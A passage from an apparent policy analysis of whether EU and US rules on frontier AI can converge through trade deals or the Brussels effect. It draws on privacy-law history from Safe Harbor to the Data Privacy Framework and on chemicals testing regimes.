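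In the same week, 35 countries signed a second text that deals with regulation directly. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, in the version published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, supports "pro-innovation regulation" and a "pro-growth regulatory environment". It refers to "secure and trusted" AI but includes no promise to test models or report incidents. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the text as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, which is stronger than the statement's wording. A government could sign the statement and still argue that safety testing helps innovation by making people trust the product. The European Commission's notice of the EU's own signature, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), mentions only the supply-chain declaration.

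Washington then tried to make membership more demanding. In August the State Department drafted a letter telling members that they could not also belong to a rival Chinese AI coalition, according to Il Foglio's *Trump wants to impose a binary choice on AI* (2026). In November it proposed the broader economic security pact that EU countries objected to because of its vague definitions, its language on superintelligence and the risk to their regulatory autonomy. The AI Act does not use the word "superintelligence", so European governments would have been endorsing a term with no settled meaning in their own law. Vague definitions are also riskier in a security pact than in a glossary, since a partner may later cite them when asking for an export ban.

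Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Neither the EU nor any of its member states signed, including the three that had joined Pax Silica early. The more likely reason is the objections Europeans had raised three days earlier. The format may also partly explain their absence, because the event was called a "Founders Retreat" and all seven founders signed, although India, Qatar and the Emirates signed without being founders.

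The declaration provides for five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience. The last could discuss how to protect model weights from theft, but none has the job of judging whether a model is safe to release. The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean supports the initiative but acknowledges that as a whole it has produced few tangible results.

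### What the two sides have aligned

Trade bargaining has brought Europe closer to the United States on chips, export controls and supply chains, at least in stated intentions. In these areas Washington has something that Europeans need, and both sides worry about China. Model safety has neither advantage in a trade negotiation. The current US administration does not want more obligations for American developers, and the Commission does not want to make concessions to keep the ones it already imposes. Europe made its request for mandatory testing outside trade talks, in the call that von der Leyen signed with 21 countries in September.

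Transatlantic talks have begun to touch on access to frontier models. In June the United States placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, and then lifted them, but the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. Axios reported in July that the Commission was seeking access to Mythos and that frontier models would probably be on the agenda of a planned EU-US technology dialogue. Washington could use access as leverage against European rules, but this might backfire. Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, warned that such limits could harden Europe's position by feeding fears that outsiders can switch a critical technology "on and off" (Dinzeo, 2026, *EU tech head pitches digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break*).

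That dialogue could still show that trade bargaining can extend to model safety. It would do so if the AI Office and an American authority agreed to exchange incident reports, or to accept each other's inspections of how a developer protects its weights. It would also do so if the EU gave up the Commission's power to recall a model in return for cheaper steel exports, because trade officials would then have coordinated the two sides' safety rules by lowering Europe's.

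## The case that markets spread strict rules without an agreement

Some people expect Europe's rules for frontier AI to reach Americans through the Brussels effect, regardless of what trade officials agree on. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the effect in a 2012 article and developed the idea in a 2020 book.

### Bradford's theory

In the Ohio kettle example, if Europe has the stricter limit on how hot the handle may get, the company could run two production lines or fit the cooler handle to every kettle. If a second line costs more than better handles, Americans will get the European handle even though no American official asked for it.

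Bradford sets five conditions for this to happen:

- Market size: the EU has to be a market that companies can't afford to leave.
- Regulatory capacity: the EU needs officials who can write workable rules and punish companies that break them.
- Strict standards: the European rule has to be stricter than the others, or following it everywhere would change nothing.
- Inelastic targets: whatever the EU regulates must be unable to escape by moving. Shoppers in Lyon stay in Lyon, while an investor can move money abroad overnight.
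- Nondivisibility: making different versions for different markets has to be impossible or too expensive.

The last condition explains why a company would do more than the law requires. Bradford, quoted in Jens Frankenreiter's *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022), writes that a company has reason to adopt one standard when its production is "nondivisible across different markets". It also has reason to do so when using a single process saves more money than following looser rules elsewhere would.

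In the de facto Brussels effect, companies change their behaviour while foreign law stays the same. In the de jure effect, other governments adopt rules modelled on Europe's. The first can lead to the second, because a company that already bears the cost of a strict rule has a reason to lobby for its local competitors to bear it too. In 1995, David Vogel called such lobbying the "California effect", after the state's strict limits on car exhaust.

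### Two forecasts from 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, tentatively expected companies to follow parts of the EU's AI Act abroad and other governments to copy parts of it. They based this forecast on the Commission's 2021 draft, nearly two years before the EU adopted the law. Their strongest case was for products that the draft classed as high-risk, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers. The draft had no special duties for general-purpose models (which they called foundation models). They thought a Brussels effect might still occur for these models, because a developer would want products built on its model to satisfy European rules from the start.

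Alex Engler was more doubtful in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, published two months earlier. He expected makers of robotic arms to follow the European rules everywhere, since a second production line is expensive. LinkedIn would probably do the same, because its algorithms learn from one worldwide network of users. But he argued that code is "far more flexible" than a conveyor belt, so a company that builds hiring software separately for each client could follow the rules only for European clients and skip expensive steps such as human oversight elsewhere. He did not analyse general-purpose models.

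Nobody can yet test either forecast on its main subject, because the duties for high-risk AI will not apply before December 2027. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, written after the EU adopted the Act, also found it too soon to measure the effect. It argues that the theory may overestimate the law's global impact, based on the structure of the AI market and the form of the Act.

Later evidence supports Engler's caution about other governments. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* reports that the Act has inspired few imitators. Ugo Pagallo, a legal scholar whom CEPA cites, blames the Act's complexity, since it combines product-safety audits, fundamental-rights tests and voluntary codes in one statute. One exception is Chile, whose legislature is following the Act to a significant extent, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act*. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the Trade and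 Technology Council would help European rules spread, but the Council has since gone dormant. They also thought it plausible that American states, notably California, would copy European rules even if Congress did not.

### Frontier AI and the first four conditions

The EU has about 450 million consumers, and a few multinational companies dominate frontier AI, which makes it easier for EU rules to spread to other countries. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that the absolute size of the European market influences whether a company stays in it, while its size relative to the company's other markets influences whether the company follows European rules elsewhere. The big developers have good reason to stay, but Europeans are probably a minority of their customers, so their incentive to follow European rules elsewhere is weaker.

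Europe's formal regulatory capacity appears strong. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes powers that no American state has. But the AI Office has not yet used them to fine a frontier developer or order a recall, and companies may take them less seriously until it does. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports doubts among some members of the European Parliament, who note that most leading developers are based outside Europe. The Office can still fine these companies, but it has less access to staff and computers in California.

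The EU's rules are stricter than the American states' on some points, such as manipulation, and looser on others, such as publishing frameworks. Frankenreiter notes that when neither of two laws includes all of the other's requirements, the strictest standard combines both. A developer that wanted one practice for all its markets would therefore combine requirements from the EU, California and New York.

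The condition that companies cannot escape the rules is mostly met, because the AI Act applies to companies that sell in the EU wherever they have their headquarters. A developer could try to avoid the law by keeping its strongest model for internal use. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to rely on this, because models they never release publicly may still fall under the Act. If that reading is right, the Act covers more of American laboratories' internal work than its exclusion for research models suggests.

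### What can differ by country

Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer is very unlikely to train a second one just for Europe. It normally has one model to test. If it checks before release whether that model can help someone make a pathogen, the result applies in the United States as well as in Europe. Security also affects every market, because a thief who steals the weights from one data centre has the model that everyone uses. In this respect a frontier model is more like Engler's conveyor belt than his hiring software.

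But a developer can act on a test result differently in different countries. Suppose the test finds that the model would give a novice real help with a pathogen. The developer could retrain the model to refuse, which would protect people everywhere. It could instead block dangerous questions only for European accounts, or release the model in the United States and keep it out of Europe. Any of these could satisfy European law, but only retraining necessarily makes the American product safer. Keeping the model out of Europe would not protect Europeans very well, since a pathogen made in America could reach them.

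The extra European tests protect Americans before release only if the first launch includes Europe. A developer that launched in the United States in March and in Europe in June could run them in between, after Americans had been using the model for weeks.

Companies already have some of the tools for treating regions differently. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models while they are running, reports that in May 2026 Anthropic let customers choose whether their requests ran in the United States or anywhere in the world. It also reports that Google let customers keep their logs in a chosen region, although some Gemini 3 services ran only globally. These options change where the computing happens or where the data is stored, but not the model itself. Still, a company that can sort requests by region could probably apply a different filter in each one.

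Developers can vary documents between jurisdictions even more easily. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that developers' privacy policies refer mostly to the few jurisdictions with binding rules and serious compliance risks. Mistral has also published additional terms that explain who is responsible for what under the AI Act. Testing and security are therefore the frontier duties most likely to spread without an agreement. Incident reporting is among the least likely, because a developer can send a report to Brussels without telling anyone in Washington.

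### Products that Europe got late or not at all

For years, developers have given Europe different release dates, features and licences. Google opened its chatbot Bard to Americans and Britons in March 2023 but to EU users only in July, after Ireland's data protection authority raised questions. Apple kept Apple Intelligence off European iPhones until spring 2025, citing the Digital Markets Act. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU the following February.

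Meta used a licence to restrict European use of its Llama 3.2 models, which it released for download in September 2024. The licence gave individuals living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the versions that handle images, though Europeans could still use products that others had built on those versions. Meta put the same restriction on Llama 4 in 2025. The model files were identical everywhere, so Meta divided the market using only a paragraph of legal text.

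Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reports an estimate that 11% of advanced language-model releases were delayed or blocked in Europe compared with the United States, so developers usually include Europe in a launch. The study attributes this 11% to data protection rules, and the Apple case was about competition law. All four products above also predate August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for frontier models began to apply. They show that companies can separate the two markets, but they are weak evidence of whether a duty to test for severe risks would lead companies to do so.

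### What American websites did after Europe's privacy law

People most often assume a Brussels effect in data privacy. When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, Google and Facebook changed their privacy policies for users everywhere, including Americans. Frankenreiter asked whether other companies had done the same. He tracked the privacy policies of 693 websites, 357 of them popular American or other non-European sites, from November 2017 to October 2019. He also had 150 of the non-European sites' policies checked by hand against nine of the GDPR's requirements.

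In October 2018, 52 of the 150 sites met more than half of the requirements for European users, but only 10 did so for American users. Amazon, for instance, rewrote the privacy policies on its European sites and left the American one unchanged. Pinterest showed everyone the same text but reserved some of the new rights for Europeans.

Frankenreiter also tested Bradford's explanation that companies adopt one standard to avoid the cost of running two systems. If that were the reason, small sites and sites with many European visitors should have been the most likely to treat everyone alike. He found that large sites were more likely to do so, and the share of European visitors made no clear difference. He suggests some companies wanted to reassure their customers or discourage American regulators from stepping in.

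A company's reason for applying European rules everywhere matters for the dispute over trade barriers. If high costs force it to do so, Americans live under a standard that their own legislators did not choose, and the US government has a fair complaint. That complaint is much weaker if the company adopted the standard because it thought American customers would like it.

Privacy policies only state what companies promise to do, so the study could miss changes that companies made without announcing them. Frankenreiter cites other research which found that websites everywhere used fewer outside services after the GDPR took effect. But a newer study, *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026), directly observed how 525 globally popular websites behaved when visited from ten countries, and reached a conclusion similar to Frankenreiter's. The sites connected to about half as many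 trackers on average when visited from the EU as when visited from elsewhere, and only 28% showed a cookie banner in all ten countries. The paper calls this a moderate Brussels effect and says that EU law acts mainly as a "Brussels shield", protecting people in Europe and few others.

A website can easily check where a visitor is and load fewer trackers, but a developer cannot run safety tests on only the part of a model that serves one country. The privacy record is therefore a poor guide to what will happen with safety tests. It is more useful for predicting what will happen with filters, user rights and paperwork, which a frontier developer can also vary by country.

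### Who signed the Code of Practice

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Many of the others are smaller firms that probably have no model above the systemic-risk threshold, so the safety chapter matters to only a few of the 21.

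Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, as Reuters reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), so it has to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. No major Chinese developer is listed as a signatory.

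xAI is hostile to regulation, so its decision to accept the safety chapter is encouraging, even though it turned down the other two. But the signatures are weaker evidence for a Brussels effect than they look. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Whether they signed for the benefits or under pressure, the companies were responding to European law in Europe. There is a Brussels effect only if they also follow the code for models or customers that European law does not cover.

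### Whether the Code changed developers' frameworks

No published study seems to have measured whether developers rewrote their safety frameworks because of the Code. The frameworks came first. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish their own. The Code's drafters started work later that year, so influence over the basic idea of a framework with risk tiers mostly ran from the companies to the drafters.

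Some later changes do fit the Code. In September 2025, two months after the Code was published, Google DeepMind's framework added harmful manipulation, a risk that the Code covers but the state laws do not. However, the company presented the change as building on its own research. xAI published a finished framework in August 2025, three weeks after it said it would sign, but it had already promised one at Seoul and was late. In April 2025, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. If OpenAI restored it and cited the Code as the reason, that would be evidence of the Code's influence.

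Developers can also write a separate document for each law. In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for California's SB 53 and kept its older voluntary policy alongside it. Even when a company changes a document, it may not change its conduct. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026) argues that the Act should not be judged by whether companies mention it in their policies. The article is mainly about people harmed by AI systems, but the point applies equally to safety. For example, testing whether a model manipulates people matters if a bad result can delay its release.

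### Where California and New York got their ideas

California's SB 53 closely resembles the Code, but the dates make it less likely that California copied it. Senator Scott Wiener added the frontier duties to his bill on 9 July 2025, the day before the Commission published the final Code. He said they were based on the recommendations of an expert group that Governor Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047. That 2024 bill would have required safety plans, and it predated the first draft of the Code. New York's legislature passed its original RAISE Act in June 2025, also before the final Code, and the later amendments followed California.

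The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations also suggests that the states did not copy Brussels, because they would probably have chosen 10<sup>25</sup> if they had. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, traces the 10<sup>26</sup> figure to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked. Before either state acted, Caputo already saw regulators in several jurisdictions using similar tools, alongside a "surprising degree of self-regulation" by the companies.

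European influence is still possible. Drafts of the Code had been public since November 2024, so California lawmakers could have read them. The best evidence for an indirect effect is a letter that OpenAI sent to Newsom in August 2025. The company asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. California did not agree, but the request is roughly what the theory predicts, since a company facing a European rule wanted its home state to accept the same work.

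The simplest explanation for the resemblance between the EU, California and New York rules is that lawmakers in all three places drew on what the leading companies were already doing or had promised to do. Developers sometimes ask for similar rules without mentioning Europe. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Anthropic's chief executive called for outside evaluators without acknowledging that much of this was already European law.

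### The weakest common practice

If legislators follow what companies already do, the shared standard may be only as strict as the least careful major developer will accept. Competition pushes standards down. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If several developers took the same approach, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them, and a law based on common practice would do little to prevent it.

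Defenders can reply that a law makes it harder for developers to weaken their safety practices. In California, a large developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version and justify the change. The AI Act goes further, because the AI Office could use the Act's "state of the art" requirement to hold a slow developer to the testing practice of the best one. The Code's call for independent evaluators also went beyond standard industry practice.

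This is a good answer for Europe if the Office is willing to tell a developer that its testing is out of date, but a weaker one for California, where a developer may choose a low standard at the start and keep to it.

### Telling a Brussels effect from parallel development

Similar laws and similar frameworks fit both explanations, so more examples of them will not settle the matter, but an order from the AI Office might. Suppose the Office required a developer to strengthen a safeguard that the developer had considered good enough, and no American law required the change. Parallel development could not easily explain the change, because the developer had already decided against it. If the developer then gave American users the stronger safeguard too, a European rule would have spread to the United States without an agreement. If it changed only the European version, the AI Act would be protecting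 only Europeans, and Americans would need their own law or a negotiated rule to get the same protection.

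## Data privacy: three agreements, two struck down

Europe and the United States have relied on negotiated rules for personal data longer than for any other digital subject. Since 2000, US commerce officials and the European Commission have made three arrangements that let companies send Europeans' data to the United States. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020. It is now considering a challenge to their successor, the Data Privacy Framework.

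### Why the two systems clash

Since 1995, EU law has in principle barred companies from sending personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately. Otherwise a company could escape European privacy law by moving its servers abroad. The Commission can lift this restriction for a country with an *adequacy decision*, a finding that the country protects personal data well enough for it to flow there freely.

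Suppose a French company wants an American cloud provider to store its staff records. If an adequacy decision is in place, the company can send the records as easily as it could to Germany. Otherwise, it usually has to rely on standard contractual clauses, a model contract in which the provider promises to protect the data to European standards.

The United States has no general privacy statute. Congress has passed laws for particular kinds of data, such as medical records and credit reports. For other data, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, acts mainly against companies that deceive their customers or treat them unfairly. In the late 1990s the European Commission could not plausibly call these protections adequate, and the Clinton administration did not want a European-style statute.

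### Safe Harbor, 2000 to 2015

David Aaron, the American commerce official who led the talks, proposed that the Commission judge the protection offered by companies that volunteered for stricter rules, rather than American law as a whole. A company that wanted European data would publicly commit to seven principles, such as telling people how it used their data and letting them see it. Each year it would certify to the Commerce Department that it was following the principles. If it broke its promise, the FTC could pursue it for deception.

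The Commission accepted this arrangement in July 2000, although the European Parliament had asked for improvements. More than 4,000 companies had joined by 2015. Enforcement was weak for years. Chris Connolly of the Australian consultancy Galexia checked the official list in 2008 and found that only 348 of its 1,597 entries met the most basic requirements. The FTC brought its first Safe Harbor cases in 2009.

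Henry Farrell, a political scientist, argued in *Constructing the International Foundations of E-Commerce* (2003) that bargaining strength alone could not explain why the two sides reached a deal. Each side began by defending its own system, but through discussion officials arrived at an option that neither had considered, a mixture of European legal standards and American self-regulation. Farrell's account is among the best evidence for trade forums, because commerce officials invented a workable mechanism by arguing with each other.

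Gregory Shaffer, a legal scholar, put more weight on pressure. In *Globalization and Social Protection* (2000), he argued that the threat to cut off data gave American companies a reason to improve their practices and strengthened privacy advocates in Washington. He also argued that world trade rules made it harder for the United States to retaliate. Shaffer published before the Commission approved Safe Harbor, so his evidence concerns the threat more than the arrangement.

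Farrell and Shaffer were both explaining a dispute over what companies do with data. Safe Harbor fell because of what governments do with it.

### The Schrems I judgment

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), disclosed how the agency collected data from American technology companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, complained to Ireland's data protection regulator that his data was not safe from the NSA once Facebook's Irish subsidiary sent it to the United States. The regulator rejected the complaint, partly because the Commission had found Safe Harbor adequate. An Irish court then asked the CJEU whether that finding prevented the regulator from investigating.

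The judges said it did not, and they went on to examine whether the Commission's finding was valid. The CJEU's *Schrems* (2015) sets out their reasoning, which runs as follows:

1. A foreign country's protection does not have to be identical to Europe's, but it has to be "essentially equivalent", in practice as well as on paper.
2. Companies may certify themselves only if someone can effectively detect and punish those that break the rules.
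3. Safe Harbor's principles bound the companies that joined it. They did not bind American public authorities.
4. When the principles conflicted with the demands of American national security or law enforcement, companies had to disregard the principles.
5. The Commission had made no finding that American law limited this access or gave people a remedy against it. The FTC could hear only commercial disputes. The Commission itself had reported in 2013 that US authorities were using the data beyond what national security strictly required, and that Europeans had no way to see, correct or erase it.
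6. Under EU law, a government that gives itself general access to the content of people's communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. If it also denies them any legal remedy, it fails to respect the essence of the right to judicial protection.

The Court annulled the Commission's decision on these grounds and said it did not need to examine the content of the Safe Harbor principles. The officials' long negotiation over those principles therefore did not affect the outcome. The judges faulted the Commission for not making the necessary finding about American law, so it could try again with a fuller assessment.

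### Privacy Shield, 2016 to 2020

The Commission adopted Privacy Shield nine months later, in July 2016. Companies again certified themselves to the Commerce Department, under somewhat stricter principles, and more than 5,300 had joined by 2020. This time the American negotiators also got promises about surveillance from other departments. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence sent a letter describing the limits on its agencies. The Secretary of State promised an Ombudsperson in the State Department to look into complaints from Europeans.

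Schrems had meanwhile renewed his complaint, asking the Irish regulator to stop the transfers Facebook now made under standard contractual clauses. When the case reached Luxembourg, the Court ruled on both the clauses and Privacy Shield.

The Court began with the scope of EU law. *The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250* (CJEU, 2020) explains that the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, covers a transfer between two companies for commercial purposes even if a foreign security agency may later process the data. Governments therefore could not remove the case from the Court's jurisdiction by calling it a matter of national security.

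The CJEU (2020) then examined the surveillance powers themselves, which the Commission had this time assessed and approved. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows American agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. A special court approves whole programmes once a year but does not check whether the agencies have chosen each target properly. The CJEU found that Section 702 set no limits on surveillance for foreign intelligence and gave no guarantees to the non-Americans it might target. Executive Order 12333 also let agencies access data on its way to the United States without judicial review. A 2014 directive from President Obama restrained both kinds of surveillance but still allowed bulk collection without clear enough limits. The CJEU concluded that the programmes went beyond what was strictly necessary.

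The judges also found that Europeans had no real remedy. The American government acknowledged that individuals could not enforce Obama's directive in court. The Ombudsperson did not make up for this, because that official was appointed by the Secretary of State, reported to the Secretary and could apparently be dismissed without special grounds. Nothing in the Commission's decision suggested that the Ombudsperson could give the intelligence agencies binding orders. EU law entitles people to an independent tribunal, which could have given such orders.

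The Commerce Department could not have repaired either defect, because Congress wrote Section 702 and the President controls the executive orders. Commerce officials could ask other agencies for letters of assurance, but those letters could not give Europeans the right to sue.

Standard contractual clauses remained valid, on the condition that the exporter and the recipient check whether the recipient's national law allows it to comply with them. If it does not and the exporter keeps sending data, the regulator must stop the transfer. This was awkward because Section 702 applies to data sent under the clauses just as it did to data sent under Privacy Shield. In May 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for relying on the clauses and ordered it to suspend the transfers. A new adequacy decision took effect before Meta had to suspend them.

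### The Data Privacy Framework and its review court

President Biden prepared the way for that decision in October 2022 by signing Executive Order 14086. According to eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*, the order strengthened privacy safeguards on American intelligence gathering, and a regulation from the Attorney General created a Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints from Europeans.

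The order closely follows the CJEU's two objections. On surveillance, it allows agencies to collect communications only for listed purposes and only as far as is "necessary" and "proportionate", both terms from EU law. However, the President can add purposes and keep an addition secret for national security reasons.

A European seeking a remedy complains through their national data protection authority, and an official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence investigates. If the complainant is dissatisfied, three judges from the review court review the case, and their ruling binds the intelligence agencies. The judges come from outside the government, and the Attorney General may remove them only for reasons such as misconduct. Because the file is secret, a special advocate argues for the complainant. The complainant learns only that the review either found no violation or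 ordered a remedy, and is not told which.

The Commission adopted the framework in July 2023, and companies certify themselves much as they did in 2000. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports more than 3,700 participants in November 2026, well below Privacy Shield's total in 2020.

Schrems's organisation noyb objects that the review court is a court in name only. It is part of the Justice Department, and noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) points out that its independence rests on an executive order the President can change at any time. Defenders can reply that the Commission could suspend the framework if that happened. Suspension would punish the United States for breaking its promise, but it would not restore Europeans' remedy.

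### Latombe's challenge

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, to annul the framework. The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. The judges found that the review court's independence was adequately safeguarded. They also rejected his argument that agencies need approval before they collect data in bulk, because the review court can examine the collection afterwards.

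SCL's *EU General Court rejects legal challenge to EU-US data transfer framework* (2025) reports that the judges found American protection sufficient when the framework was adopted, in 2023 under Biden. EU Law Analysis (2025) describes this focus on the time of adoption as a departure from earlier case law, since the Court of Justice had said in *Schrems* that judges must also consider later developments. The General Court's choice was defensible because it was applying the usual rule for a direct action against an EU measure. Latombe's defeat therefore gives little indication of whether the framework is adequate under Trump.

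Latombe has appealed, asking the Court of Justice to set the judgment aside and annul the framework, according to the official notice (EUR-Lex, 2025). Microsoft has received permission to support the Commission in the case, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft поможет Еврокомиссии отстоять механизм передачи данных из ЕС в США* (2026). The Court had not ruled by 19 November 2026, when Duball's article appeared.

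### The oversight board without a quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an American agency whose members can inspect classified surveillance records. Under Biden's order, it reviews each year whether the spy agencies follow the new limits, The Record reports. This review matters to Europe because the Court of Justice requires the Commission to keep checking that American protection works in practice, and the Commission cannot read the NSA's files.

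In January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democratic members. This left one Republican, Beth Williams, on a board that normally has five members and needs three to conduct oversight business (Nextgov, *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*, 2026). Travis LeBlanc, one of the dismissed members, told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that the board cannot issue its own reports or guidance without a quorum.

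LeBlanc and another dismissed member, Edward Felten, sued. JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025) reports that a federal judge ruled for them in May 2025 and ordered their reinstatement. The D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, suspended that order in July. The appeal was still open in November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, warned that the case could affect other agencies.

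The board still operates. Its staff write reports under rules that the full board adopted in October 2024, and PCLOB's *Events and Press* records that Williams met the EU's justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, in July 2026 to discuss the board's role under Biden's order. But when the staff published a favourable report on Section 702 in April, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union dismissed it as the work of a single member who puts the administration first. The report may be accurate, but a European judge would still want to know who had checked it, and review by the one member left after the President fired the others offers little assurance.

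The board's troubles do not automatically end the framework. The limits on surveillance and the review court formally remain in place, but the Commission has lost much of its independent evidence that the agencies respect them.

### The Supreme Court and the FTC

A further problem arose on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the firing of an FTC commissioner. Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits* summarises the ruling as giving presidents unlimited authority to dismiss members of independent agencies. The ruling probably makes it harder for LeBlanc and Felten to win. It also affects the commercial half of the framework, because EU treaty law requires an independent authority to supervise data protection, and the Commission had relied on the FTC for that. The Commission's decision mentions the FTC 259 times, by noyb's count.

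In July the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, asked the Commission to review the framework. Duball reports that officials on both sides defended it in November. Alex Greenstein of the Commerce Department said that the FTC could still enforce companies' promises and that most complaints would be settled long before they reached the agency. Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. She said her colleagues were still assessing the ruling with the Americans.

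Klingvall's distinction matters because the Court based both Schrems judgments on government access. It is only partly reassuring, because the commercial side remains largely untested in court and *Slaughter* gives Schrems a new argument against it. Schrems told Duball's publication in August that his lawyers were drafting another challenge, but he had not filed it by mid-November.

### Two readings of the record

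The record can be read favourably. One or another of the three agreements has been in force for about 22 and a half of the 26 years since July 2000, and companies used contracts to keep most data moving in the gaps. Thousands of firms could trade even though the two legal systems remained very different. American promises on surveillance also improved. Washington offered Europeans nothing in 2000, an Ombudsperson in 2016, and in 2022 a review court whose rulings bind the agencies. This sequence fits Shaffer's argument about pressure well, except that judges did more than trade negotiators to press for the later concessions.

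The unfavourable reading is that the negotiators repeatedly obscured a conflict they had no authority to settle. Congress has amended Section 702 since 2008 but still lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant. Companies bore the consequences of the failures, especially in 2020, when the Court refused to keep Privacy Shield in effect for a transition period. Unlike the two annulled frameworks, the current one has a body that can give the agencies orders. The General Court thought this mattered, and noyb goes too far in calling the current framework largely a copy of the earlier ones.

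Many Americans also complain that Europe holds them to a standard it does not fully apply to itself, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The complaint has some merit, although the Court of Justice has also restricted what data European governments can make telecoms companies retain and hand over. This complaint helps explain why Congress has felt little need to rewrite US surveillance law to satisfy the Court.

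The record supports the favourable reading on the issues the commerce officials controlled. They devised a system that let companies with different legal duties at home meet a common set of principles, and no European court has struck down those principles. The unfavourable reading is right about surveillance, where the officials could only pass on promises made by others.

For frontier AI, too, an executive promise is only as durable as the law behind it and the courts' view of that law. Suppose the Commission agreed to accept CAISI's tests of a model as proof that a developer had met its testing duty under the AI Act. The Commerce Secretary changed CAISI's name and tasks in 2025 without a vote in Congress, and a successor could change them again. Someone in Europe might also challenge the agreement in court, where judges could ask whether the AI Act permits it and whether the American tests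 are as thorough as the Commission assumed. The judges might be less strict than they were about privacy, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees independent supervision of personal data but contains no equivalent right to well-tested AI models. Even so, the Commission could more easily defend relying on a duty in an American statute, such as California's incident-reporting rule, than on a White House pledge.

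## Chemicals and product testing: separate rules, shared test results

Europe and the United States have differed as much over chemicals as over personal data, and trade talks did not align their laws. But since 1981 their regulators have had to accept each other's laboratory tests. Officials have tried similar arrangements for products from pleasure boats to medicines, with mixed results. This record is highly relevant to frontier AI because it shows when one regulator will trust another's evidence.

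### REACH and the Toxic Substances Control Act

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 let about 62,000 chemicals already on the market stay there without a safety review. A company with a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making it, but did not have to test it first. The EPA could order tests if it found that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, but that risk was hard to show without test results.

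To restrict a chemical, the EPA had to prove the risk and then choose the least burdensome remedy. In 1989, after ten years of preparation, it banned most uses of asbestos. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban two years later, partly because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail.

Europe's older law had a similar gap, since it exempted about 100,000 substances that were on the market before September 1981. The EU closed the gap in 2006 with REACH, a regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. Any company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance per year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply safety data, with more data required for larger volumes. The Food Packaging Forum, a Swiss foundation, describes the principle as "no data, no market" and contrasts it with the American system,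 in which regulators have to prove that a substance poses an unreasonable risk. REACH can also require companies to get permission for each use of the most hazardous substances.

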